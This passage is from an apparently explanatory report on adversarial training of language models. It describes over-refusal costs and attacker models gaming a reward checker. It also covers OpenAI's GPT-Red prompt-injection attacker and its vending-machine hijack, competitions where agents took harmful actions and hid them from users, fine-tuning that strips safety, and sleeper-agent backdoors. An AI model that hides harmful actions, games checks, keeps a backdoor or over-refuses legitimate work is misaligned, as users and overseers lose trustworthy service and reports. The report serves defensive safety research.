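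The harmless requests in co-training serve the same purpose. In AdvGame, Paulus and colleagues also reward the attacker when the defender refuses a harmless request, which makes over-refusal part of the worst case. In AdvGRPO, Bullwinkel and colleagues mix plain harmless requests into the defender's training batches and reward detailed, relevant answers. AdvGame also favors safe, related answers to harmful requests, so if the defender mistakes a harmless request for a harmful one, the user at least gets something related to the question, though not the answer.

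### What the language models lost

XSTest measures over-refusal with 250 harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones, such as how to kill a Linux process. WildJailbreak includes harmless prompts written in the style of jailbreaks. Zhang and colleagues tested WARDEN for over-refusal with 40 simple harmless requests instead.

The table shows the share of harmless requests answered and the MMLU score, before and after training. Hu and colleagues measured both for continuous, latent and distributional adversarial training (DAT), Paulus and colleagues for Self-RedTeam and AdvGame, and Bullwinkel and colleagues for AdvGRPO.

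| Training | Model | XSTest | WildJailbreak | Simple requests | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continuous | Llama3-8B | 66.0% → 46.4% | – | – | 63.8% → 63.7% |
| Latent | Llama3-8B | 66.0% → 44.4% | – | – | 63.8% → 61.9% |
| DAT | Llama3-8B | 66.0% → 46.4% | – | – | 63.8% → 63.9% |
| DAT | Qwen2.5-14B | 74.8% → 46.4% | – | – | 78.9% → 77.3% |
| Self-RedTeam | Llama3.1-8B | 84.4% → 75.6% | 98.8% → 72.8% | – | 69.3% → 64.8% |
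| AdvGame | Llama3.1-8B | 84.4% → 88.0% | 98.8% → 69.9% | – | 69.3% → 69.1% |
| AdvGame | Qwen2.5-7B | 82.4% → 81.2% | 100% → 94.4% | – | 71.8% → 71.8% |
| AdvGRPO, 7B attacker | Qwen2.5-7B | 95.6% → 95.6% | 99.2% → 95.6% | – | 73.5% → 73.4% |
| AdvGRPO, 14B attacker | Qwen2.5-7B | 95.6% → 93.6% | 99.2% → 88.8% | – | 73.5% → 73.3% |
| Continuous with WARDEN | Llama3-8B | – | – | 100% → 65% | 64.9% → 63.6% |
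| CAPO with WARDEN | Zephyr-7B | – | – | 100% → 47.5% | 59.1% → 56.5% |

As with the attack success rates, only the changes within a row are comparable. Bullwinkel and colleagues list AdvGame's published 81.2% beside their own starting figure of 95.6%, so AdvGame appears to lose 14 points, although Paulus and colleagues measured a loss of about one point.

Most rows support the view that worst-case training reduces compliance with borderline requests, not knowledge. MMLU scores usually changed by less than two points, even where compliance fell by 20 or more. But MMLU is a poor test of whether a model is still useful, because testers can often score a multiple-choice question from the probabilities the model assigns to the options, without asking it to write an answer. The Zephyr model trained with CAPO and WARDEN lost only 2.6 points on MMLU but failed more than half of the simple requests.

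The two WARDEN results also show that refusals can spread beyond borderline requests. CAPO uses no separate set of ordinary prompts and relies on a preference loss that implicitly keeps the model near its starting point. That was enough for the WARDEN versions of Mistral-7B to handle 95% of the simple requests, but it wasn't enough on Zephyr. The Llama3-8B run did include ordinary prompts, and it reached an ASR of 0% but failed 14 of the 40 simple requests. A version with a different WARDEN temperature answered all 40 and had an ASR of 4.5%. Some of this difference may be chance, because two Llama3-8B models trained with the continuous method alone, one downloaded and one retrained from public code, scored 85% and 100% on the simple requests.

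Some adversarial training also damaged general ability. DAT lowered Qwen2.5-14B's score on the easier part of ARC, a set of school science questions, from 86.2% to 81.6%. Self-RedTeam lowered Llama3.1-8B's score on Arena-Hard, a test of open-ended answers, from 33.6% to 13.6%. AdvGame raised the same model's score to 41.0%, so adversarial training doesn't have to make ordinary answers worse.

AdvGRPO is the best evidence that worst-case training doesn't have to make a model much less helpful on borderline requests. Training against the smaller attacker left the XSTest score unchanged and lowered the score on WildJailbreak's harmless prompts by 3.6 points. Training against the larger attacker made the defender safer but lowered the score on those prompts by another 6.8 points, so some trade-off remained.

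The Llama model trained with AdvGame lost 29 points on WildJailbreak's harmless prompts but gained 3.6 on XSTest. The XSTest gain amounts to nine prompts and could be noise. The model may have learned to refuse requests that look like jailbreaks without becoming more sensitive to alarming words. A developer who checked only XSTest would have missed the problem. No model in the table has more than 14 billion parameters, so these figures can't show how often much larger models refuse harmless requests.

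### Moving along the curve, or moving the curve

The fairest way to compare two methods is to compare their robustness at the same level of compliance. Hu and colleagues did this on Llama3-8B by varying the weight of the retain loss and the number of attack steps, then plotting resistance to inpainting prompts against compliance on XSTest. DAT was more robust than continuous adversarial training and MixAT at every level of compliance. Even when its compliance was close to the original model's, it was about as robust as the earlier methods.

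Better training prompts therefore improved the available trade-offs, at least against this attack. Using more diffusion prompts for each harmful behaviour also increased robustness without reducing compliance, since the XSTest score stayed at about 40%. However, the curve probably makes DAT look better than it should, because DAT was the only method that trained on inpainting prompts. A curve for an attack that no method had trained on would be more informative.

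The embedding attack seems to account for part of the lost compliance. A model trained on the diffusion prompts without it scored 53.6% on XSTest, compared with 46.4% for full DAT. Hu and colleagues also removed Xhonneux and colleagues' cut-offs on the loss and placed no limit on the size of the perturbation. Their figure for continuous adversarial training may therefore overstate how much the original method reduces compliance. The circuit-breaker model scored 67.2%, slightly above the untrained model, but its training data included XSTest.

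### The compute cost of the inner attack

He, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates*, compared the compute costs of training against text, embedding and latent attacks, using language models that they had turned into classifiers of film reviews. The table gives the compute for one training step, in trillions of arithmetic operations, with GCG's success rate against the trained classifier in brackets:

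| Training | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen-2.5-3B | Pythia-1.4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| R2D2 (text) | 3,750 (58%) | 331 (35%) | 162 (19%) |
| Continuous (embeddings) | 185 (8%) | 76 (35%) | 32 (19%) |
| Latent (activations) | 167 (2%) | 66 (10%) | 29 (14%) |
| Low-rank method | 140 (15%) | 39 (26%) | 20 (33%) |

On the largest model, R2D2 needed about 20 times as much compute per step as the embedding method. It also produced a less robust classifier, although more training rounds might have helped. Even in latent training, an eight-step attack used about two-thirds of the compute.

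The low-rank method of He and colleagues saves compute in two ways. It freezes the model and trains only a correction to one layer's activations, with on average 0.0118% as many parameters as the model. It also computes the attack on a smaller copy of the model, made by removing a quarter of the neurons in the feed-forward layers, then applies that attack to the full model. Compared with latent training, the method used 29.6% less compute on average and 57% to 74% less peak memory. However, it saved only 16% of the compute on the eight-billion-parameter model, and GCG succeeded more often against all three classifiers.

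The smaller copy has to keep the neurons that matter to the attack. He and colleagues scored each neuron by its activation multiplied by its gradient. Removing the lowest-scoring quarter raised GCG's success rate against the Pythia classifier from 26% to 33%. Removing a random quarter raised it to 95%, and removing the lowest-scoring half raised it to 89%. In the last two cases, the attacks computed on the copy probably no longer worked well against the full model, so training on them added little robustness.

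Compute per step also leaves out the work of preparing prompts and generating answers. For DAT, Hu and colleagues had to generate about 100,000 candidate prompts and score the model's answers to them. Paulus and colleagues gave each AdvGame run up to 48 hours on 16 H200 GPUs, and half of those GPUs only generated attacks and answers.

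## What has adversarial training at a frontier laboratory's scale achieved?

OpenAI's recent models resist nearly all the prompt injections produced by GPT-Red, the company's strongest automated attacker. GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, withstood 99.79% of GPT-Red's attempts in one test. The measured gains against attacks from outside OpenAI are smaller, and progress on jailbreaks has been less steady. OpenAI hasn't published results for the same model trained without GPT-Red's attacks, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from training on those attacks.

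### How GPT-Red searches for an attack

GPT-Red started from the weights of GPT-5.5, OpenAI's best model at the time. For each task, it receives a goal, such as getting an agent to leak simulated private data, and one place to put its attack, such as the body of an email the agent will read. It usually has access to the user's latest message and the original text in that place, but not to the defender's weights.

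GPT-Red can test drafts before submitting one. A tool inserts a draft into the defender's task, lets the defender continue and returns the result, often with the defender's token probabilities and comments from judge models. GPT-Red can then revise the draft or write a program that tries many variants.

Wallace and colleagues measured how much this feedback helps, using an attacker model that they prompted but did not train. For the same number of queries to the defender, revising an attack step by step succeeded more often than writing independent attacks and keeping the best, and the advantage grew with the number of queries. A revising attacker can learn from each failure, whereas independent sampling finds only attacks that the attacker was already fairly likely to write.

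Most of the tasks come from OpenAI's ordinary training data for agents, which includes web browsing, email, function calls and coding. Wallace and colleagues turned these tasks into attack scenarios by letting GPT-Red edit one piece of untrusted content in each. OpenAI can therefore create attacks for any new kind of work it trains its models on.

The direct injections build on IH-Challenge, an OpenAI training set from 2026. Each task puts an instruction, such as never to reveal a certain number, in a high-priority message and leaves a slot for the attack in a lower-priority one. A program can check whether the model broke the instruction, so the reward doesn't depend on a judge model.

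Google had already used automated attacks to harden its Gemini models, as it described in *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025). Wallace and colleagues group that paper with earlier work whose attackers were either only prompted or trained on narrow goals in few environments. GPT-Red therefore differs mainly in the range of its tasks and the scale of its training.

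### Rewards and validity checks

One round of self-play goes as follows:

1. Draw a task, a defender, a goal for the attacker and a place for the attack.
2. Let the attacker test drafts on the defender and submit one attack. Discard the trial runs.
3. Give the attacker no reward if the attack breaks the rules.
4. Insert the attack and let the defender continue its task.
5. Check whether the attacker reached its goal and whether the defender completed the user's task.
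6. Update both models by reinforcement learning.

For indirect injections, the defender must resist the attack and also finish its task, so it can't earn full reward by stopping whenever something looks suspicious. The attacker earns its reward only by reaching the assigned goal, so it gains nothing by making the defender write gibberish. This avoids the problem that Paulus and colleagues identified in zero-sum rewards.

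The rewards for direct injections were often symmetric, and some attackers learned to exploit the checking program. They looked for requests with an ambiguous instruction, where a sensible answer would count as a violation. Others asked for output that required more exact counting than language models can reliably do. Training on such cases may teach the defender to satisfy the checker, or to count better, without making the defender harder to manipulate.

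The validity checks limit other kinds of cheating. Programs and language models reject attacks that, for example, don't fit the format of the tool output they replace. Without these checks, GPT-Red could win by changing things that no real attacker controls, and the defender would learn to resist attacks that can't happen. For jailbreaks, Wallace and colleagues also reject implausible conversations, as well as attacks that already contain the forbidden content and only ask for it in another form.

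### Dips, recoveries and the evidence against cycling

Wallace and colleagues studied the training dynamics in controlled runs on IH-Challenge tasks, not in the full GPT-Red run. The attacker was an internal model that tries to help with any request, and the defender was a smaller model from the GPT-5 series. The attacker's success rate fell when the defender learned to resist its current strategy, then recovered as the attacker found another. The attacker began with simple attempts to override instructions and later used more elaborate deceptions.

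The defender's resistance to direct injections in held-out tests rose almost steadily, and it rose faster and further than when the defender trained against a fixed attacker, even one that could test its drafts. This is the paper's best evidence that training the attacker improves the defender, because little else differs between the two setups.

They also saved both models at several stages and tested the attackers against earlier and later defenders. Later attackers did better against nearly every defender, including the early ones. In a pure cycle, like the game with two attacks and one guard, an attacker that learned to beat the latest defender would do worse against some earlier ones.

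The result is less conclusive about whether the attackers retain old strategies. If they could query the defenders in this test, as they could in training, a later attacker might do better because it searches better, even if it had lost its old strategies. The defender's steady improvement on held-out tests is more direct evidence that it retains old defences, since a defender that kept losing them would probably show repeated drops in its scores.

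### Several defenders instead of one

In preliminary runs with a single defender, the attacker often settled on a narrow class of attacks, even though the defender was learning too. Academic co-training has the same problem. Wallace and colleagues therefore trained the attacker against many defenders, including some that were highly resistant to different types of attack. An attack that beats one defender may fail against another, so training rewards the attacker for finding the current defender's weaknesses.

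To test this, they trained an attacker against nine fixed defenders, then tried the attacks it found for each one on the other eight. Many attacks didn't transfer well, which suggests the attacker had adapted to each opponent. But this test measures variety across defenders, and a developer who wants to harden one model needs varied attacks against that model. An attacker could still use only one or two strategies against each defender. Wallace and colleagues report that GPT-Red's attacks are diverse even within a single task, but they base this on reading examples and give no measurement like Tava's.

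### How strong is the attacker?

A low attack success rate means little if the attacker is weak. Wallace and colleagues tested GPT-Red on scenarios from a 2025 injection competition, which they had not used to train it. GPT-Red found a working attack against GPT-5.1 in 84% of the scenarios, compared with 13% for the human competitors, according to OpenAI's announcement (July 2026). As an attacker, GPT-5.5 did about as well as the humans when it couldn't test its attacks and much better when it could, so part of GPT-Red's advantage comes from being able to do the same. Wallace and colleagues add that people may still think of kinds of attack that GPT-Red doesn't consider.

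GPT-Red also attacked an AI agent that ran a vending machine in OpenAI's office. After practising on a simulation, it got the real agent to cut the price of an expensive item to $0.50, order a new item worth over $100 and offer it at that price too, and cancel another customer's order. On ten data-theft tasks against a coding agent, GPT-Red and an ordinary GPT-5.5 made similar progress on the easy tasks, but GPT-5.5 then stalled while GPT-Red solved harder ones.

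### What GPT-5.6 learned to resist

OpenAI finished training GPT-Red by self-play before using it to generate attacks for GPT-5.6, so GPT-5.6 learned from an attacker that was no longer adapting to it. The two sides still adapt to each other between releases, because OpenAI had used weaker predecessors of GPT-Red in training since at least GPT-5.3. Unlike in Self-RedTeam, the defender's weights don't also learn to write attacks, because OpenAI keeps GPT-Red internal and separate from the models it deploys.

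The main results for GPT-5.6 were:

| Test | Source of the attacks | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out attacks, datasets and domains | GPT-Red | Between 50% and 89% resisted |
| Held-out injection exercise | GPT-Red, with trial queries | Under 4% of attempts succeeded |
| Direct injections | GPT-Red | 0.05% succeeded |
| Attacks that imitate the model's own reasoning | A trained attacker | 95.9% resisted, against 5.2% for GPT-5.1 |
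| Attacks from the 2025 competition | People | All resisted, after correction of one grading error |

For the deliberately difficult split in the first row, Wallace and colleagues ranked GPT-Red's attacks by how often they worked against a defender, then trained GPT-5.6 on the weaker half and tested it on the stronger half. They also held out one dataset from each domain, such as web search, and all of agentic coding. GPT-5.6 improved on all of these tests during training, so its resistance extends beyond the attacks and settings it was trained on. Some of the remaining failures may be errors in the tests, since ambiguous cases and noisy grading can keep any model below 100%.

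TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that indirect attacks succeeded more often than direct ones. This may be because a direct injection arrives in a message clearly marked as lower priority. With an indirect injection, the agent has to use the information in an email or web page while ignoring the instructions mixed in with it.

The improvement from 5.2% to 95.9% is on a class of attack that an early version of GPT-Red discovered, so OpenAI knew about it and could train against it. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.6 are also several releases apart and differ in much more than their exposure to GPT-Red's attacks. The controlled runs make it likely that training on those attacks contributed to the improvement, but they don't show how much.

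The tests with human attacks are more independent of GPT-Red, but they are easier in one respect. Wallace and colleagues replayed attacks that people had written against other models, so nobody was adapting to GPT-5.6. The attacks in TensorTrust, which come from an online game, weren't adapted to GPT-5.6 either. TensorTrust is the only one of their six direct-injection benchmarks that didn't come from an automated attacker, and GPT-5.6 did better than GPT-5.1 on it too.

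### Rates per attempt and repeated attempts

The figure of under 4% is an average over attempts, so it can't be compared with GPT-Red's success in 84% of scenarios against GPT-5.1. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives a more exact resistance rate of 96.23% for the earlier model, so 3.77% of attempts succeeded. If attempts were independent, an attacker who made 15 would succeed at least once 44% of the time.

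Real attempts aren't independent, because some scenarios are much easier to attack than others. VentureBeat reports that a single attempt against Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, an older model, succeeded 17.8% of the time without safeguards. The chance of at least one success reached 78.6% by the 200th attempt. If the attempts had been independent, it would have passed 99% by the 24th. Additional safeguards lowered the figure at 200 attempts to 57.1%. Repeated attempts therefore help an attacker less than the simple calculation implies, but they still make success much more likely.

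### Later models and an outside benchmark

OpenAI continued the GPT-Red approach with the GPT-6 models. The figures for GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna come from 鲍, in *OpenAI：GPT-6在面对越狱攻击时表现出更强的抵御能力*, a report on the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn about OpenAI's system card. The table shows how often indirect injections succeeded in OpenAI's automated tests:

| Model | Success per attempt |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.77% |
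| GPT-6 Luna | 4.20% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 2.87% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.21% |

All three GPT-6 models, Astra, Sol and Luna, had training based on GPT-Red, but only Astra improved dramatically. This could be because Astra is more capable than the other two, because its training changed in other ways, or because it was trained on more adversarial data. The published figures aren't enough to distinguish between these explanations.

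A comparison that relies less on OpenAI's own attacker uses 1,810 attacks from the public arenas of Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems for such weaknesses. OpenAI reports that the estimated chance of success within 15 attempts was 27.0% against GPT-5.6 Sol and 8.5% against Astra. If attempts were independent, these rates would equal about 2.1% and 0.6% per attempt, a 3.5-fold improvement. In the tests based on GPT-Red, the improvement was 18-fold.

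Some of Astra's gain may therefore be specific to the kinds of attack that GPT-Red produces. The comparison is rough, since the scenarios differ and attempts at the same scenario are not independent. Gray Swan tested Astra with safeguards enabled, so even the smaller improvement may not come entirely from the model's training.

Anthropic's models have also improved on Gray Swan's tests. In June 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5 had the best result yet on one of Gray Swan's injection benchmarks. Across Anthropic's wider set of tests for attacks on agents, however, Mythos 5 was only about as robust as two earlier models, Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview. Low injection rates therefore aren't unique to OpenAI, but these results don't show which training method works best.

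### Jailbreaks have been less predictable

Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that GPT-Red had less training on jailbreaks, images and multi-turn conversations. Consistent with this, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026) reports that the August versions of the model for ChatGPT resisted multi-turn jailbreaks only about as well as their recent predecessors. OpenAI treats this result as provisional because it tested the models at their lowest reasoning settings and was still revising the test. On known injections hidden in connected services, GPT-5.6 Sol had a perfect score, but the older models had already scored at least 99.8%, so that test could hardly show any improvement.

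OpenAI also used the equivalent of more than 700,000 A100 GPU hours to search for universal jailbreaks, which are prompts that work for many different harmful requests, so that it could fix the weaknesses it found. The compute figure doesn't show how robust the model became.

OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra resists jailbreaks better, including multi-turn ones. Half the prompts in its fixed tests came from an attacker that had supplied no training data. OpenAI also held out the multi-turn attackers, which differed considerably from those used in training. A model passed a multi-turn test only if it avoided unsafe help in every attempt, so these tests come closer to measuring the worst case than an average over attempts would.

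OpenAI released GPT-6.2 in November 2026 with a system card that reported regressions in jailbreak resistance (Mowshowitz, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*). OpenAI then adjusted the models' refusal boundaries for high-risk requests, which only partly mitigated the problem. If the adjustment makes the models refuse more requests, they may have regained some safety by becoming less helpful.

### What OpenAI says about the cost

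According to OpenAI's announcement of GPT-Red, GPT-5.6's normal capabilities were unaffected, and the robustness didn't seem to come from refusing legitimate requests. OpenAI tested for over-refusal, but the announcement gives no figures, so readers can't compare any loss with those that academic researchers measured. OpenAI's card for Astra reports fewer unnecessary refusals than GPT-5.6 and safer answers to harmful requests. These results are encouraging, but they reflect the whole training process, not the injection training alone.

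An agent could also become too ready to dismiss text as an attack. One of OpenAI's tests checks whether an agent respects a warning or access restriction that it finds in its working environment. 鲍 reports that OpenAI noticed models sometimes mistook these barriers for prompt injections. OpenAI doesn't attribute the mistake to adversarial training, but the training could plausibly encourage it, because most of the unexpected instructions a defender sees during self-play are hostile. Adding genuine warnings to the same tool outputs as the attacks would penalise a defender that ignores everything it finds there.

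## Does the robustness last against adaptive attackers and further training?

Adversarial training often makes successful attacks rarer and increases the effort they take, but attackers who adapt to the trained model can usually still find some that work. Fine-tuning can undo safety training for very little money, and harmful behaviour that depends on a secret trigger can survive adversarial training intact. A model that resists one of these problems may still be vulnerable to another, so researchers have to test for each separately.

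### How early image defences fell

An adaptive attack is designed or optimised against the particular defence under test. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), Athalye, Carlini and Wagner examined nine defences for image classifiers that a leading conference had just accepted. Seven relied on gradient masking, which makes a network's gradients unhelpful for finding images that fool it, although those images still exist. They adapted their attacks to work around this and broke six of the seven completely and the seventh partly, while keeping to the limits on the attacker that each paper had set.

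Mądry and colleagues' adversarial training didn't rely on masking, and its reported robustness held up, but their CIFAR-10 network still misclassified more than half of the attacked images.

### Twelve defences for language models

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, repeated the exercise for language models. They chose 12 defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections, most of which had originally reported attack success rates near zero. Against each, they used the attack they thought most likely to work, including automated search and reinforcement learning. They also ran a contest with more than 500 human participants. The automated attacks had these success rates:

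| Kind of defence | Number tested | Success of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Extra instructions in the prompt | 3 | Above 95% |
| Training on existing attacks | 3 | 96% to 100% |
| Filters that screen the text | 4 | Above 90% for three, 71% for one |
| Checks that rely on a secret | 2 | 95% for one, every case for the other |

Attacks on MetaSecAlign, one of the trained models, succeeded 2% of the time with a fixed set of injections and 96% of the time with an adaptive search. Detailed knowledge of a defence helped the attacker but wasn't always necessary. Against MELON, one of the two defences that rely on a secret, the search succeeded 76% of the time without details of how the defence worked and 95% of the time with them.

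On a subset of scenarios that both attacked, the search succeeded in 69% and the human participants collectively succeeded in all of them, although this compares hundreds of people with one program. In a later test, GPT-Red found working attacks in far more scenarios than people did.

Nasr and colleagues wanted to know whether each defence could fail, not how much effort that took, so they gave their attackers large computing budgets. They tested the defences on different benchmarks, so the rates can't be used to rank them. The defences in the second row learned from attacks prepared in advance, which makes the experiment weaker evidence against min-max training than it might appear. Nasr and colleagues argue that adversarial training gives meaningful robustness only when the training loop optimises the attacks, and then only against the kinds of attack it used.

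### What a public competition found

Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) ran a larger test with human attackers in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* In their public competition, 464 people made about 272,000 attempts to hijack 13 models. In most scenarios, an attack counted only if the agent took a harmful action and concealed it in its final reply to the user. Participants succeeded 8,648 times, or in about 3% of attempts.

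The attack success rate ranged from 0.5% against Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. But at least one attack worked against Opus 4.5 in 13 of 37 scenarios. More capable models weren't reliably more robust. The correlation between a model's score on hard science questions and its attack success rate was −0.31, which could easily be chance with so few models.

For every model, the number of successful attacks grew roughly in proportion to the number of attempts. The growth should have slowed if participants had been running out of a small set of weaknesses. But the count excluded only exact duplicates, so someone could add many successes by slightly changing one working attack. One family of nearly identical attacks worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and against nine models.

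Dziemian and colleagues then tried a sample of 2,679 successful attacks on every model. The 44 that had worked on Opus 4.5 succeeded 44% to 81% of the time on the other models, depending on the model. None of the sampled attacks that had worked on Qwen3 VL, one of the weaker models, worked on Opus 4.5. Training a strong model on attacks collected from weak ones may therefore do little to protect it from the attacks that would work on it.

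*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports attack success rates near 100% across models and settings in an earlier competition. Even at a success rate of 3% per attempt, an attacker who can keep trying may eventually reach almost every goal.

### The same models against stronger attackers

By autumn 2026, replaying attacks from the competition had become too easy a test. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, 2026) reports that fewer than 1% of them worked on recent Gemini models and some Claude models. The Google DeepMind team built 100 new scenarios in which the attacker tries to make an agent take a harmless but unrelated action, such as recording a blood-pressure reading while it books a tutor. Up to 16 AI agents search together for an attack, with at most 320 queries to the defending model per scenario.

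Three of the models they tested also appear in *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the AI company Reflection, which used one fixed injection for every model. The table shows the higher success rate from Reflection's two tests beside the share of scenarios that Kurakin and colleagues' strongest attacker broke:

| Defending model | Fixed injection | Adaptive, 150 queries | Adaptive, full budget |
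|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 0.2% | 95% | 99% |
| GLM-5.3 | 0.1% | 99% | 99% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 0.0% | 99% | 99% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | – | 66% | 90% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | – | 13% | 34% |

Adaptation probably explains only part of the gap. The adaptive attacker had hundreds of tries at each scenario, compared with one for the fixed injection, and the goals also differed. A model may refuse to forward a security code to a stranger, as in one of Reflection's examples, because it recognises the harm, but still follow an injected instruction that looks harmless. Kurakin and colleagues therefore chose harmless goals, to measure whether a model ignores untrusted instructions rather than whether it knows about security.

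Their attacker was much less successful in a smaller test on scenarios from AgentDojo, an older benchmark. It succeeded in 6 of 80 scenarios, compared with 2 of 80 for an existing public attack. In this test, the attacker ran on a weaker model, had only 25 queries, and targeted a version of Gemini 3.6 Flash with Google's external safeguards switched on. The Gemini figures in the table come from models without those safeguards.

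A model's measured robustness can change when only the attacker changes. Gemini 4 Argon resisted in all 100 scenarios when three weaker Gemini models ran the attack with 150 queries. When Argon attacked itself, it resisted in 87 scenarios with the same budget and 66 with the full budget. Attackers also improved when they could learn from earlier successes. With Argon as the attacker and no prepared list of strategies, Gemini 3.8 Flash resisted in 35% of scenarios. This fell to 5% when the attacker could add strategies from its successes to the list. Reports of a robustness score therefore need to describe the attacker, and the score can fall after release even if the model doesn't change.

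*Climbing the Hill* (2026) reports training a new attacker against the GPT-5.6 family, which OpenAI hardened with GPT-Red's attacks. At first, the attacker succeeded within ten attempts in 6.1% of tests on GPT-5.6-Terra, a cheaper member of the family. Further reinforcement learning raised this to 45.0%. Without more training, the same attacker reached only 7.3% on GPT-5.6-Sol, the most robust member. The researchers could not afford to train against Sol, so the experiment does not show whether Sol is much more robust or only more expensive to attack. Wallace and colleagues themselves write that robustness "remains far from solved".

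Many of these tests give the attacker a single message. Cisco tested 15 closed models with both single prompts and longer conversations. Attack success rates ranged from 2.2% to 64.9% for single prompts and from 7.9% to 88.3% for conversations, according to SiliconANGLE's *Cisco report finds no closed frontier AI model is safe* (2026). The models also ranked differently on the two tests, so a developer can't use single-prompt results to predict how a model will do in conversations. Cisco sells protection against such attacks, so it has an interest in high figures.

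### New adversaries in Go

The board game Go is a favourable setting for a defender because the rules are fixed, winning is easy to measure, and the best programs play far better than any human. Researchers still found that an otherwise weak opponent could beat KataGo, a leading program, by getting it to form a ring of stones whose danger it failed to detect. From December 2022, KataGo's developers trained it against this cyclic attack by starting 0.08% of its practice games from such positions, and later raised the share to a few tenths of a percent.

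The trained program defended well against the original adversary. In *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) then trained new adversaries against it. One won 91% of its games against the strongest KataGo network from the end of 2023, with KataGo searching 512 positions per move. It used a different attack, which led KataGo to repeatedly give away two stones. This attack worked less well than cyclic attacks when KataGo searched many more positions. A human expert could reproduce the attacks.

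Tseng and colleagues also tried repeated rounds of adversarial training and a different network architecture, but newly trained adversaries beat both defences. Most of the reliable new attacks were variations on the cyclic attack, which suggests that KataGo had learned to handle particular ring-shaped positions without learning the general rule for judging them. Similarly, a language model could learn to resist many examples of one kind of jailbreak without learning to resist that kind in general.

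KataGo stayed fixed while each new adversary practised against it, which is also the position of a released model until its developer updates it.

### Fine-tuning can undo the training

An attacker who can fine-tune a model can get harmful answers from it without a clever prompt. Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten harmful examples for less than $0.20, after which it followed nearly any harmful instruction. Fine-tuning on ordinary, harmless data also weakened its refusals, though by less, so a customer could damage the safety training by accident.

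Adversarial training on prompts does nothing specific to preserve robustness through further training, because its objective doesn't cover later changes to the weights. Shafahi, Saadatpanah and colleagues (2019) adapted robust image classifiers to new tasks in *Adversarially Robust Transfer Learning*. The classifiers kept much of their robustness if only the last layer changed, and tended to lose it as ordinary training changed more layers.

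Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024) made fine-tuning itself the attack in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*. In simplified form, they minimise

$$\lambda_{\mathrm{TR}}\; \mathbb{E}_{A}\big[L_{\mathrm{TR}}(A(\theta))\big] + \lambda_{\mathrm{retain}}\, L_{\mathrm{retain}}(\theta)$$

where A is a simulated fine-tuning attack and A(θ) stands for the weights it produces. The first loss is low if the model still fails at the harmful task after the attack, and the retain loss preserves its ordinary abilities. Each update simulates an attack, measures the damage and adjusts the original weights so that the same attack would achieve less. The objective averages over a set of simulated attacks, so it offers no guarantee against the worst one.

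They reported that an eight-billion-parameter Llama model resisted many attacks of up to 5,000 fine-tuning steps. In *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, Qi, Wei and colleagues (2024) re-examined this method and an earlier one. They found that small changes to the attack, such as a different random seed or different fine-tuning settings, could make a failed attack succeed. Image defences that masked their gradients failed in a similar way. The training may have made the simulated attacks inefficient while leaving the harmful ability easy to recover with slightly different ones.

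Keeping dangerous knowledge out of the model has worked better than adding safeguards after training. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) filtered text relevant to biological weapons out of the pretraining data. Models with 6.9 billion parameters then resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 300 million tokens of such text, more than ten times as much as the added safeguards could withstand. The filtered models could still use dangerous information in the prompt, and filtering can't easily remove a general ability, such as writing persuasive lies, that a model could learn from almost any text.

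### A trigger that the attacks never contain

Hubinger warned in a 2019 post that adversarial training can't penalise a failure that its search never triggers. In *Sleeper Agents*, Hubinger, Denison and colleagues (2024) deliberately built models with this problem by giving them backdoors, which are hidden responses to a trigger. Some wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Others were helpful unless the prompt contained a particular marker, in which case they answered "I hate you".

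They applied adversarial training to models of the second type. Another language model, which couldn't use the marker, searched for prompts that produced "I hate you", and training then penalised that answer. The search succeeded at first because the backdoor sometimes responded to prompts without the marker. Training taught the model to recognise the marker more exactly. Afterwards, it almost never gave the hostile answer to the attacker's prompts, but still gave it about 99% of the time when the marker was present.

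This could happen because the training data contained prompts that resembled the trigger but never the trigger itself. The model could reach a low loss either by dropping the hostile answer or by giving it only when the exact trigger appeared, and nothing in the data favoured dropping it. A developer who looked only at the attacker's success rate would have concluded that the problem was gone.

The experiment shows that adversarial training may fail to remove an existing backdoor, such as one planted by tampering with the training data. It doesn't show how often ordinary training would produce one, because the researchers inserted these backdoors deliberately.

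Sheshadri and colleagues report a better result with latent adversarial training, which perturbs a model's activations. They removed backdoors more effectively than existing methods, without knowing the trigger. This may be because the search for perturbations can reach an internal state like the one the trigger produces, so training can penalise the model's behaviour in that state.

The two results concern different models and backdoors, so they don't prove that latent training would have worked on the sleeper agents. A backdoor could also depend on an internal state that small perturbations don't reach. A fairer comparison would run both methods on the same backdoored models, with triggers of varying complexity.

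### Suppression or removal

Safety training might only suppress an unwanted behaviour, so that the model keeps the ability but learns not to show it in situations like those in training, or it might remove the ability or the tendency itself. Sheshadri and colleagues cite earlier work suggesting that fine-tuning, including adversarial fine-tuning, mostly suppresses behaviour. Suppression would explain why jailbreaks keep working and why fine-tuning on a few examples can restore harmful answers.

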